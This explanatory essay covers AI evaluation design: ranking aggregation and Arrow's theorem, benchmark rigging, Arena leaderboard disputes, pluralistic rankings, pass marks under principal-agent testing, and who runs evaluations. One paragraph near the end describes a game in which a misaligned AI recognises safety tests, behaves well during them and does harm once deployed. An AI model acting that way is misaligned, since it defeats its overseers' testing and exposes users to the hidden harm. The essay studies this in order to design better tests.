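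Mean ranks and win rates meet Arrow's other conditions but fail independence, because adding a model can reorder the others. Majority comparisons of each pair meet independence but can form a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found that mean ranks failed in this way when they ranked 15 models on MMLU's world history questions by their average rank for accuracy, speed and length. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

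Average scores avoid this problem. They fall outside Arrow's theorem because they use the size of each score, and a new entrant doesn't change anyone else's average. But they depend on the scale of each test. If the authority marked writing out of 20 instead of 100, A's total would be 230.4 and B's 226.8, so A would win with the same answers. Rescaling each test to run from the worst entrant to the best doesn't solve this, because a new entrant can then change the scale.

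HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, has used both win rates and mean scores. It began with win rates because its tests used different kinds of metric. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, the HELM Capabilities leaderboard used mean scores in 2025 because win rates depended on which models were included and could change with tiny differences in score. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a later leaderboard, also reports mean scores.

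### Diversity makes a ranking less stable

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how easily rankings change on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. Their measure of diversity is

1 − 12S/(n²(m³ − m)),

where n is the number of tasks and m the number of models. To find S, add up each model's ranks, subtract the average total from each model's total, and sum the squares of the differences. Diversity is 0 when every task gives the same order. In the three-test cycle, every tutor's ranks add up to 6, so S is 0 and diversity is 1. For A, B and C on the four skills, it is 0.56.

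To test how stable averages are, Zhang and Hardt calculated what would happen if a designer replaced some of a task's correct labels with random ones. This keeps the expected order of the models on that task but brings their scores closer together, so the task counts for less in the average. Randomising 80% of the labels for writing would have the same effect on the ranking as marking it out of 20 instead of 100. They used a program to search for the share of labels to randomise in each task that would change the overall ranking most.

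| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that swapped order | Largest move, as a share of the places available |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (8 language tasks) | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE (9 language tasks) | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (6 mixed tasks) | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Across the benchmarks that average scores, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs that swapped and at 0.77 with the largest move. For win rates, the researchers ranked the top fifth of models alone, then searched for the weaker models whose addition would change that order most. The correlations were lower, at 0.61 and 0.50, perhaps because the researchers had to fill in missing results. On more than half of these benchmarks, some model could move at least half the length of the list.

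These figures describe the most disruptive change the program could find, not a typical update. The program could reduce a task's weight to a hundredth of its original value or less. When it had to keep at least 10% of every task's labels correct, the largest move still ranged from 18% to 71% of the places available.

Part of the trade-off between diversity and stability is unavoidable, because no choice of weights can reorder models that every task ranks the same way. Instability in a diverse benchmark is therefore a reason to show how the ranking depends on the weights, but not necessarily to drop tasks. Designers can measure a benchmark's diversity and stability with *BenchBench* (2024), a free software package from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

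### How many tasks a developer must rig

A developer can also change a ranking by training its model on some of the benchmark's data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* shows that, for methods based on rankings, this is equivalent to shift bribery, a problem in election theory. In shift bribery, an outsider pays some voters to move one candidate up their lists while keeping the others in the same order. The bribed voters correspond to the tasks the developer trains on.

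When models are ranked by win rate, finding the cheapest set of tasks that puts a given model first is NP-hard. No known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

This gives limited protection, because a benchmark has dozens of tasks and standard software can solve problems of that size exactly, as it did for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. A developer also doesn't need the cheapest solution. If every task costs the same, a fast method finds a set at most one task larger than one and a half times the minimum. A developer with enough money can skip the calculation and train on every task.

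The number of tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a model to first place is a more useful measure of protection. The table gives the approximate median of this number across models.

| Ranking method | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
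| Win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Averages are easier to rig, as the authority's scores show. Before D enters, C could memorise the answers to the misconceptions test and raise its score there from 50 to 100, which would lift its average to 75.5 and put it first. Under mean rank or win rate, C would have to cheat on two skills to win, because coming first on one skill moves it up only two places on that skill, however large its margin.

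The figures are for a typical model, and strong models need less improvement to come first. On MMLU, 14% of models could come first by average score after training on at most five subjects, compared with 5% under win rates. The calculation assumes that training produces perfect scores on the chosen tasks and has no effect on the others. Real training may achieve less on those tasks, but it may also raise scores on similar ones. Win rates also allow another way to cheat, since B's developer would benefit from getting D entered.

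### Alternatives to a single fixed ranking

The authority could publish each tutor's full profile of scores. The profiles would rule out C and D for first place under any set of weights, because A beats C and B beats D on every skill. But they wouldn't show whether A or B should rank first, and a profile with 57 columns is hard to read. Developers will also advertise the columns where their tutors score well.

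Users can settle the remaining choice by setting their own weights. Suppose the authority gives problem-solving a weight of w and divides the rest equally among the other three skills. B's lead over A is then 6 − 18w points, so B wins if problem-solving counts for less than a third of the total. The authority only has to decide whether problem-solving deserves more or less than a third, which is easier than choosing an exact weight. The scores must still be on comparable scales, and an official could choose weights after seeing the results to justify a favourite.

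On a public leaderboard, letting users set their own weights also helps people with minority needs. In an example from *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), 40% of users dislike all of the top three models in a single ranking.

Game-theoretic methods calculate the weights from the results, which is useful when tests overlap. If the authority added a second, nearly identical test of problem-solving, that skill would count twice, and A's average would overtake B's, 74 to 72.8. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues propose Nash averaging to prevent this in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). The method is based on a game in which one player picks a mixture of models to get a high score and the other picks a mixture of tasks to keep the score low. The weights are the mixture of tasks at equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly.

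If the authority first rescales each skill so that the worst tutor gets 0 and the best gets 1, the equilibrium puts 4/7 of the weight on problem-solving, 3/7 on writing and none on the other two. A and B tie at about 0.71. A duplicate problem-solving test would split the 4/7 with the original and leave the scores unchanged. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that evaluators can therefore include all their data without first removing overlapping tasks.

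Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to results for 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari video games. The human tied with the best programs, which suggested that the collection was biased towards games that suited the programs.

The method's main drawback is that a few tasks can determine the whole ranking, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns. With the authority's original marks instead of the rescaled ones, all the weight goes to spotting misconceptions, and D comes second despite having the lowest average. Users also can't give extra weight to a task they consider important. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this loss of control, and that the weights depend on which models take part. A small change in scores can shift the weights abruptly.

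### Matching the method to the decision

Some decisions need only a winner or a shortlist. Gordienko and colleagues recommend publishing the majority ranking if it is consistent. If it isn't, they recommend looking for a model that beats every other. If there is none, the designer can publish the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tested this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection. Forty gave a consistent ranking, another 21 had a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 allowed a shortlist.

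The winner is also more reliable than the full ranking. When the researchers resampled the questions for MMLU subjects with a consistent ranking, the original winner still beat every other model in 87% of samples, and the whole order stayed the same in 76%.

| Decision | Suitable method | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer with clear priorities chooses a model | Weighted average | Set the weights before seeing the scores, and report how much they must change to alter the winner |
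| Many buyers with different needs compare models | Full profile with adjustable weights | Show every test, including those that developers don't advertise |
| A contest uses tests without a common scale | Win rates against a fixed panel of models | Replace the panel when most entrants beat it |
| A buyer chooses models for a closer trial | Shortlist from majority comparisons | Check whether near-identical tests are deciding the majorities |
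| A researcher looks for overlap in a large collection of tests | Nash averaging beside a plain average | Check how many tasks carry any weight |

The fixed panel keeps the main advantage of win rates but prevents a new model from reordering the others, because each model is scored only against the panel.

The school authority is a single buyer with clear priorities, so it should use a weighted average. If a tutor must never do something, such as reveal one pupil's work to another, the authority should make that a separate requirement, because high marks elsewhere could make up for the failure in an average.

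## Ranking models by users' votes

A designer can also leave the choice of tasks and weights to users. In an arena, a user types any request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The operator turns the votes into a ranking. The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena.

Arenas can cover open-ended requests that have no answer key, and new questions arrive every day, so developers can't train a model on the whole test in advance. But arenas use voters' preferences as a proxy for quality. A pupil may vote for a tutor that gives the answer over one that helps them work it out, or may not notice a factual error. To address factual errors, Arena added a leaderboard in July 2026 that combines votes with a measure of accuracy.

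### From votes to ratings

Suppose the school authority runs an arena in which teachers compare tutors. Ranking the tutors by their share of votes won would favour any tutor that happened to meet weak opponents. Arenas usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model instead. It gives each tutor a rating R and assumes that tutor A beats tutor B with probability

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

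A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The gaps between leading models are much smaller. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's top model beat the 20th-ranked one only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points.

A program finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C, the best fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. These ratings predict that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if users never compared the two. As Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Chatbot Arena counted a tie as half a win for each model. It also fixed one model's rating at 1,114, because votes determine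 only the gaps between ratings.

When every pair of models gets the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry scores rank the models in the same order as their overall win rates. So if voters' preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, adding a model to an arena can change the order of the others, just as it can in a ranking by win rate. This violates Arrow's independence condition.

Ratings are also noisy. If a model has n votes against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already precise, the standard error of its rating is about 347/√n points, so about 1,200 votes give a standard error of 10 points.

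### Publishing the best of many variants

Suppose North has ten versions of its tutor, each with a true rating of 1,200. It tests all ten privately, with a standard error of 10 points, and publishes only the one with the highest score. The highest of ten independent normal errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the expected published rating is about 1,215, even though teachers get a tutor with a true rating of 1,200.

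| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess with 1,200 votes each | Expected excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

If the authority discards the votes that North used to make its choice and collects new ones, the bias disappears. If it adds 1,200 new votes to the 1,200 old ones, the rating will still be about 8 points too high.

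In practice the variants will differ in quality. If their true ratings also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the variant that wins private testing will look about 22 points better than the average variant but will actually be about 11 points better.

### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how Chatbot Arena worked between January 2024 and April 2025, using data that covered 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that enters models in the arena.

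"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers tested many anonymous variants on Chatbot Arena before a release and could keep the weaker results private. Meta had 27 variants on the main arena shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten during the three months the researchers monitored. The researchers found no private variants from academic groups.

Researchers entered two identical copies of one Cohere model to see what a developer could gain. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

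LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several of these points. The company had published its rules on pre-release testing in March 2024, and it said any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also pointed out that the two copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. However, a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from this kind of noise.

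The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. An early version of the paper's simulation gave a gain of about 100 points. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily and had mixed real differences between variants with luck. Its own simulation of identical variants gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table above. The revised paper gives about 50 points for 20 variants. That gain would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 1,000 votes per variant, noise alone produces a standard deviation of only about 11 points, so most of the 50-point gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked the variants.

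LMArena considers that kind of gain a benefit. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said it was "a positive thing" if testing helps developers satisfy millions of people's preferences. This is reasonable if the public gets the variant that won. In April 2025, however, Meta's high-scoring entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to appeal to voters. LMArena wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the public version to the arena.

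### Who gets the votes and the data

Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared far more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily share for a model from the start-up Reka was 3.3%. LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience.

A higher sampling rate makes a model's rating more precise, but it also gives the developer more of the users' requests. Google's and OpenAI's models each received about a fifth of the arena's data. Proprietary models together received 61.4%, and models whose parameters anyone can download received the other 38.6%. LMArena put the share of these downloadable models at 40.9%, so the two estimates nearly agree when they use the same definition.

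Arena data are useful partly because requests recur. Of the requests that Cohere received through the arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the effect of training on such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on equal amounts of material containing different shares of it. They then used GPT-4o to compare the copies' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from arena users.

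| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The training made the model much better at arena-style requests without improving its general knowledge. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much among human voters. Arena has since produced evidence that its data do help with human voters. In *How to Post-Train Text-to-Image Models* (October 2026), Arena reported training an image model on 5 million of its users' votes, together with explicit quality criteria. The model rose to second place on Arena's live image leaderboard.

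Retiring models also makes the ratings less comparable, because they are calculated as if all models faced similar requests. The share of requests in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so a model that left the arena before this rise keeps a rating based mostly on English requests. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that the arena had almost or completely stopped showing, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

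### What the operator changed

In July 2025 the company began giving less weight to comparisons between models that appear often, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. This corrects for unequal sampling, but it can't show how a retired model would have handled newer requests. In September the company began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously in the arena before release. The label stays until the model receives enough new votes. LMArena had originally promised such a label only for developers that tested more than ten models at once.

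Developers that want a launch score for an unreleased model must now confirm in writing that they will release the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it can test it again. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adopts some of the paper's recommendations but not the one that would do most to prevent selective publication.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's current policy |
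|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private variant | Only the developer sees private scores, and it can withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers can test several variants, as capacity allows |
| Show models whose ratings are most uncertain more often | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

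Arena also still shares private-test conversations with the developers. It doesn't say whether it discards votes cast before a model's release once there are enough new ones. It could discard them, since in July 2026 it recalculated one model's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onward.

### Entering the same model several times

Even if an arena published every score, a developer could benefit from noise by publicly entering several copies of one model. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect, because each copy gets its own chance of a lucky score. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, it has 5 of the 14 entries, and its chance rises to 36%.

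Each copy also competes against the other models, which can raise or lower their ratings. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect is small when there are many models and many votes per pair. In that case, adding another copy always benefits a developer whose model has a realistic but uncertain chance of winning.

They tested this on data from January 2026, treating Arena's published ratings as the true ones and simulating new votes. With one extra copy, some models rose by seven places or more. Copies helped most on specialised leaderboards such as the one for coding, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models and many models with similar ratings.

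Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, works without detecting copies:

1. Each developer submits its models and lists them in order, best first.
2. Users vote, and the platform calculates Bradley-Terry ratings as usual.
3. The platform lowers each model's rating to the lowest rating among that model and the ones its developer listed above it.
4. The platform ranks all models by these corrected ratings.

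Suppose North enters two copies of a tutor, and one gets a rating of 1,215 and the other 1,190.

| Which copy was lucky? | Ratings before correction, in North's order | Ratings after correction | North's best rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one North listed first | 1,215 and 1,190 | 1,215 and 1,190 | 1,215 |
| The one North listed second | 1,190 and 1,215 | 1,190 and 1,190 | 1,190 |

North's best corrected rating is always that of the copy it listed first. Because North has to choose the order before the votes come in, the second copy doesn't give it another chance at a high rating. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, a developer can gain almost nothing by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once. In their simulations, the average gain from copying was close to zero, although a few models still rose by about two places.

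The correction can also make ratings more accurate. If developers list their models in the true order, the largest error in any rating can't increase, though an individual rating may get worse. But if North wrongly lists a tutor with a true rating of 1,150 above one with a true rating of 1,250, the better tutor's rating will fall to 1,150, and more votes won't correct it. In the simulations, the method remained more accurate than the current one until the developers' lists contained roughly as many wrongly ordered pairs as there were models.

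Developers may also have a reason to submit a false order. If North's freely downloadable tutor could win the leaderboard for such models, North may list it first so that an unlucky score for a better, closed model can't lower the tutor's score. Applying the correction separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, but two models could then appear in different orders on different leaderboards. Another version of the correction ignores the developer's order when the votes clearly separate two models, which protects against developers' honest mistakes.

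A larger gap is that the proofs assume all models enter at once. In a real arena, a developer could enter copies one after another and put each new one at the top of its list until one got a lucky score. An arena using the method would have to restrict changes to the lists.

### How few votes can decide first place

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. Their program estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models' ratings, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ratings to confirm the change.

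| Arena | Votes | Removals that changed first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-bench, with human judges | 3,355 | 92 |

On Chatbot Arena, the top two models were versions of GPT-4. The second-place model had lost one vote to the 43rd-ranked model and one to the 45th, and removing those two votes moved it into first place.

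Losing to a weaker opponent lowers a model's rating more than an ordinary loss does, because a vote's effect on the rating is proportional to the difference between the result and the predicted probability of winning. That difference is 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent and 0.95 for a loss to one that the model should beat 95% of the time. Even so, a single such upset lowers the rating of a model with 10,000 votes against similar opponents by less than a tenth of a point. Two votes can therefore change first place only when the leaders are practically tied.

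The program searched for the most damaging removals, so the result doesn't show what would happen if two random votes went missing. Rankings outside AI can be sensitive too. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in an NBA ranking. Huang and colleagues think MT-bench is sturdier because experts judged carefully designed questions. But it also compared only six models, which may have differed more in quality.

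When models are nearly tied, the operator should show that their order is uncertain. Since November 2025, Arena has published a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose margins of error lie entirely above its own. The range helps readers who look at it, but the leaderboard still lists one model first, and its developer will advertise that result.

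Careless and dishonest votes can also distort the rankings. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. They also cite studies in which deliberate manipulation changed the top ranks. Arena now removes votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically unusual.

### When users want different things

More votes can't solve every problem, because a single rating assumes that all users agree about quality apart from random variation. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* examines what happens when they don't. Suppose 60% of teachers like brief explanations and rank six tutors, from best to worst, A, B, C, D, E, F. The other 40% like detailed explanations and rank the tutors in the opposite order. Each tutor gets 60% of the votes against any tutor later in the alphabet, so the arena ranks them from A to F. If a teacher who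 likes detail tries the top three, she gets the three she likes least.

The arena can't detect this from the votes alone. The paper constructs another population that produces exactly the same 60-to-40 results, but in which every user's favourite is A, B or C, so the same top three would suit everybody. To tell the two populations apart, the arena has to know which votes came from the same person.

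The paper proposes a condition called local stability. A list of k models is locally stable if, for each model left off, at most 1/k of users prefer it to everything on the list. The top three, A, B and C, fail because 40% of teachers prefer F to all of them, which is over the limit of one third. Replacing C with F makes the list locally stable, because every teacher's favourite is then on it. A full ranking must have a locally stable top k for every k, and the order A, B, F, C, D, E does.

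The researchers' method builds such a ranking by asking each user to compare several pairs of models. It picks models that suit many users, sets aside the users those models represent well, and picks the next models for the remaining users. The number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to k.

The proven guarantee is much weaker than the condition itself. For a full ranking, the share of users who prefer an excluded model to all k models on the list could be as high as about 64/k, so the guarantee is only informative for lists of more than 64 models. However, in simulations with 20 models and groups of users based on the topics of real arena requests, the method met the 1/k limit at every list length, while the Bradley-Terry ranking exceeded it for the top four or five models in some settings. The simulated users had fixed preferences, whereas a real teacher might want a brief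 explanation of fractions and a detailed one of geometry.

Arenas already publish separate rankings for different kinds of request, and some researchers recommend giving up on a single ranking. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Chughtai and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 89,000 votes on 52 models in 116 languages and proposes small portfolios of models instead. Separate rankings help users who know which group they belong to, but they divide the votes, which makes each ranking noisier and gives developers more to gain from entering copies of a model.

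How much the school authority gains from representing both groups depends on how many tutors it can license. If it can license only one, A will satisfy the most teachers. If it can license two and let teachers choose, A and F will give every teacher a favourite. The two highest-rated tutors, A and B, will leave 40% of teachers with the two they like least. Either pair would satisfy local stability, because 40% is below the limit of one half, so the authority should also check how many teachers like at least one tutor on its list.

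## Setting a pass mark and choosing who evaluates

A ranking identifies the best tutor on offer, but even that one may not be good enough for pupils. When an evaluation determines whether a company may release or sell a system, the designer has to set a pass mark. The evaluation can then err by passing a system that isn't good enough (a false approval) or failing one that is (a false rejection).

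Suppose the school authority wants tutors that are 80% accurate and considers 75% too low. One tutor of each kind takes the 500-problem test.

| Pass mark | Chance that the 75% tutor passes | Chance that the 80% tutor fails | Average loss if a false approval costs £300,000 and a false rejection £100,000 | Average loss if those costs are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 32% | 1% | £98,000 | £36,000 |
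| 78% | 7% | 12% | £32,000 | £43,000 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 47% | £49,000 | £142,000 |

Of these marks, 78% is best when false approvals do more harm than false rejections, and 76% is best when false rejections do more harm. In the first case, the authority should approve a tutor only if it is more than 75% likely to be a good one. Raising the mark always reduces false approvals but increases false rejections, and only a longer or better test reduces both.

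### How the pass mark affects who applies

The table is based on a fixed pool of applicants, but a lenient pass mark also attracts developers with bad products. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, study a regulator (the principal) and a company (the agent) that knows whether its product works and decides whether to apply.

In their example, a drug trial costs $10 million, and a useless drug passes 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average by applying. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average (0.05 × $1 billion − $10 million). Suppose there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs pass 80% of the time. If all the companies apply, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless.

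Applying stops being profitable for a company with a useless product when

false-pass rate ≤ cost of the test ÷ value of approval,

which is 1% here. Bates and colleagues applied this rule to simplified versions of the US drug regulator's standards, assuming trials that cost $50 million in total. The table shows the average profit from submitting a placebo.

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
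|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in both of two trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| Success in one trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.9% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

They contrast this with an earlier analysis, which called for false-pass rates between 1% and 30%, depending on the type of drug, but did not consider how looser standards would change companies' decisions to apply. Deterrence doesn't always require a stricter test, however. If approval is worth only five times the cost of the trial, a false-pass rate of 20% is low enough to deter companies from applying with ineffective drugs, and the usual 5% rejects more effective drugs than necessary.

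Bates and colleagues also prove that a regulator who knows nothing about the mix of applicants gets the best worst-case result by ensuring that no applicant can profit from a useless product. If nearly all potential applicants have useless products, any rule that lets them profit will do more harm than the few good products can offset.

Real companies are often unsure whether their products work, and the rule doesn't deter all of them. Suppose the false-pass rate is 0.5%, approval is worth $1 billion and a company's drug has a 1% chance of being effective. The company's chance of approval is 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 0.5% ≈ 1.3%, which is worth $13 million, so it will pay $10 million for the trial. If many such companies apply, 38% of their approved drugs will be useless.

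The regulator can still limit the share of approvals that are false. A company that judges its chances correctly applies only if its chance of approval is at least 1%. False passes can account for at most 0.5 percentage points of that chance, so at most half of approvals are false. To cap the share at 5%, the regulator would need a false-pass rate of 0.05%. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) proves a general limit of this kind and shows that it can't be tightened without further assumptions about the applicants.

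### Cheap tests and repeated attempts

AI tests are much cheaper than drug trials. If a test costs $10,000 and approval is worth $1 billion, the false-pass rate has to be below one in 100,000. That would require a pass mark of about 83% on the authority's 500-problem test, and a tutor with a true accuracy of 80% would reach it less than 5% of the time.

The authority could charge an entry fee instead. If the contract is worth £1 million, a pass mark of 78% gives a company with a 75% tutor an average gain of just under £70,000, so applying would have to cost at least that much to deter the company. With a pass mark of 80%, about £5,000 would be enough. A high fee would also keep out small companies with good tutors, unless the authority refunded it to those that passed. The fee would then have to be higher to have the same deterrent effect.

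If a developer pays the full cost of every attempt, repeated attempts don't change the rule, because each one loses money on average. But AI developers pay most of their costs once, so another attempt costs little. If a developer pays $10 million once and then gets ten independent attempts at a $1 billion approval, the false-pass rate for each attempt has to be about 0.1% instead of 1%.

Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the theory to companies that can keep collecting data and stop whenever the results look good. Their solution uses a running measure of evidence that doesn't grow on average if the product is useless. For example, the authority could start a tutor at 1, multiply by 0.80/0.75 after each right answer and by 0.20/0.25 after each wrong one. For a 75% tutor, the average multiplier is

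0.75 × (0.80/0.75) + 0.25 × (0.20/0.25) = 1.

A 75% tutor has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however many new questions it answers. If the authority approved tutors at 100, an entry cost of £10,000 would therefore deter developers of 75% tutors from competing for the £1 million contract. An 80% tutor would reach 100 after about 660 questions on average.

The regulator can also give partial approval as evidence accumulates. With an entry cost of $10 million, it could allow profits of $100 million once the evidence reaches 20 and another $500 million once it reaches 100. A useless product has at most a 5% chance of reaching the first threshold and a 1% chance of reaching the second, so on average it earns at most $5 million from each, which is just enough to cover the entry cost.

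The protection disappears if a developer can abandon a bad run and start again without paying. A designer therefore has to record every attempt and decide when a slightly changed model counts as a new entry.

### How far the comparison with drugs goes

The drug model assumes that approval determines profit. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) justifies this by assuming that buyers can't tell for some time whether an approved drug works. Teachers would notice within weeks that an AI tutor gets sums wrong, so the developer of a useless tutor would earn less than the model assumes, and a less strict test might deter them. But teachers might never notice that the tutor leaks pupils' data. The assumption is therefore more realistic for hidden risks than for everyday usefulness.

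Bates and colleagues also assume that there is no hidden action, meaning that the company can't influence the result once it has chosen to apply. But AI developers can train for the test, so a tutor that would have passed 1% of the time may pass far more often after a month of such training. The formulas apply only if the designer has estimated the false-pass rate for a bad product whose developer has prepared for the test.

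An AI system may behave differently when it recognises a safety test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game in which an evaluator first tests one copy of a possibly misaligned AI. The AI gets 0 if the evaluator doesn't deploy it and 1 if it takes its preferred, harmful action after deployment. If it can recognise the test, it can behave well there and do harm once deployed, for a guaranteed payoff of 1. If it can't tell the test from deployment, it has to misbehave with the same probability d in both. Its expected payoff is then (1 − d) × d, which is at most ¼. With nine tests that it can't distinguish from deployment, the maximum falls to about 0.04. More testing therefore hardly helps unless the tests are realistic enough that the AI can't recognise them.

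### The evaluator's own interests

So far the regulator has wanted only what is good for the public. Laufer, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption in *Strategic Evaluation: Subjects, Evaluators, and Society* (not to be confused with Truong and colleagues' similarly titled work on secret tests). Their model has three players: a subject who takes the test, an evaluator who designs it, and society, which delegates the job to the evaluator.

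The model classifies any system a developer might build by four yes-or-no conditions: whether the developer can build it with the effort available, whether it passes the test, whether the evaluator wants it to pass, and whether society wants it to pass. This gives 16 combinations. Besides lucky or gamed scores and poor proxies, the model allows for a third fault, an evaluator whose aim differs from society's.

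One of the paper's examples is grade inflation. Students like high grades, and a university that gives them may receive better teaching reviews and larger donations. Neither side has a reason to complain, so a two-player model can't explain what is wrong. An auditor whose clients return after favourable reports is in a similar position. In another example, a law student takes golf lessons to get past a firm's test of "cultural fit". She is gaming the test, but the test is unfair, and society is better off if she passes. The paper's model clearly distinguishes these cases, though it doesn't predict how common they are.

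In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model a developer who can spend effort on influencing the evaluator to give more weight to tasks its system does well. The return on that effort grows with the rewards for a high score and with how easily outsiders can influence the benchmark's design. For example, tutor B led tutor A by 1.5 points when the authority gave its four skills equal weight. If A's developer persuaded the authority to raise the weight on problem-solving from 25% to 40%, A would win by 1.2 points without improving. Esposito and Zhang think the more common method is choosing which tasks to include and when to retire them.

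They also argue that private companies invest too little in good tests because much of the benefit goes to others. If a new set of questions would cost £50,000 to write and save schools £200,000, but its producer could charge only £40,000 for it, nobody would write it without outside funding. They recommend public funding, secret questions and open procedures, including disclosing who governs the benchmark and how its experts are chosen.

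The capture result follows almost directly from assuming that effort can shift the weights, and the paper doesn't measure how often this happens. Its data concern a different claim, that experts who can write hard questions are scarce. The data come from micro1, which recruits professionals to produce and evaluate AI training data. Esposito is micro1's chief economist, according to Tech Policy Press. The company would benefit if governments paid more for expert evaluation, so independent wage data would strengthen the scarcity claim.

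### Who tests AI systems now

Many safety evaluations still begin with the developer. Dave, Truong and colleagues note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tied their release decisions to internal capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, describes a typical process in which internal teams test first for dangerous capabilities and then the safeguards, and outside assessors may also take part. Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to lower its standards once it has seen the results and wants to release the model. But the company still chooses the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results.

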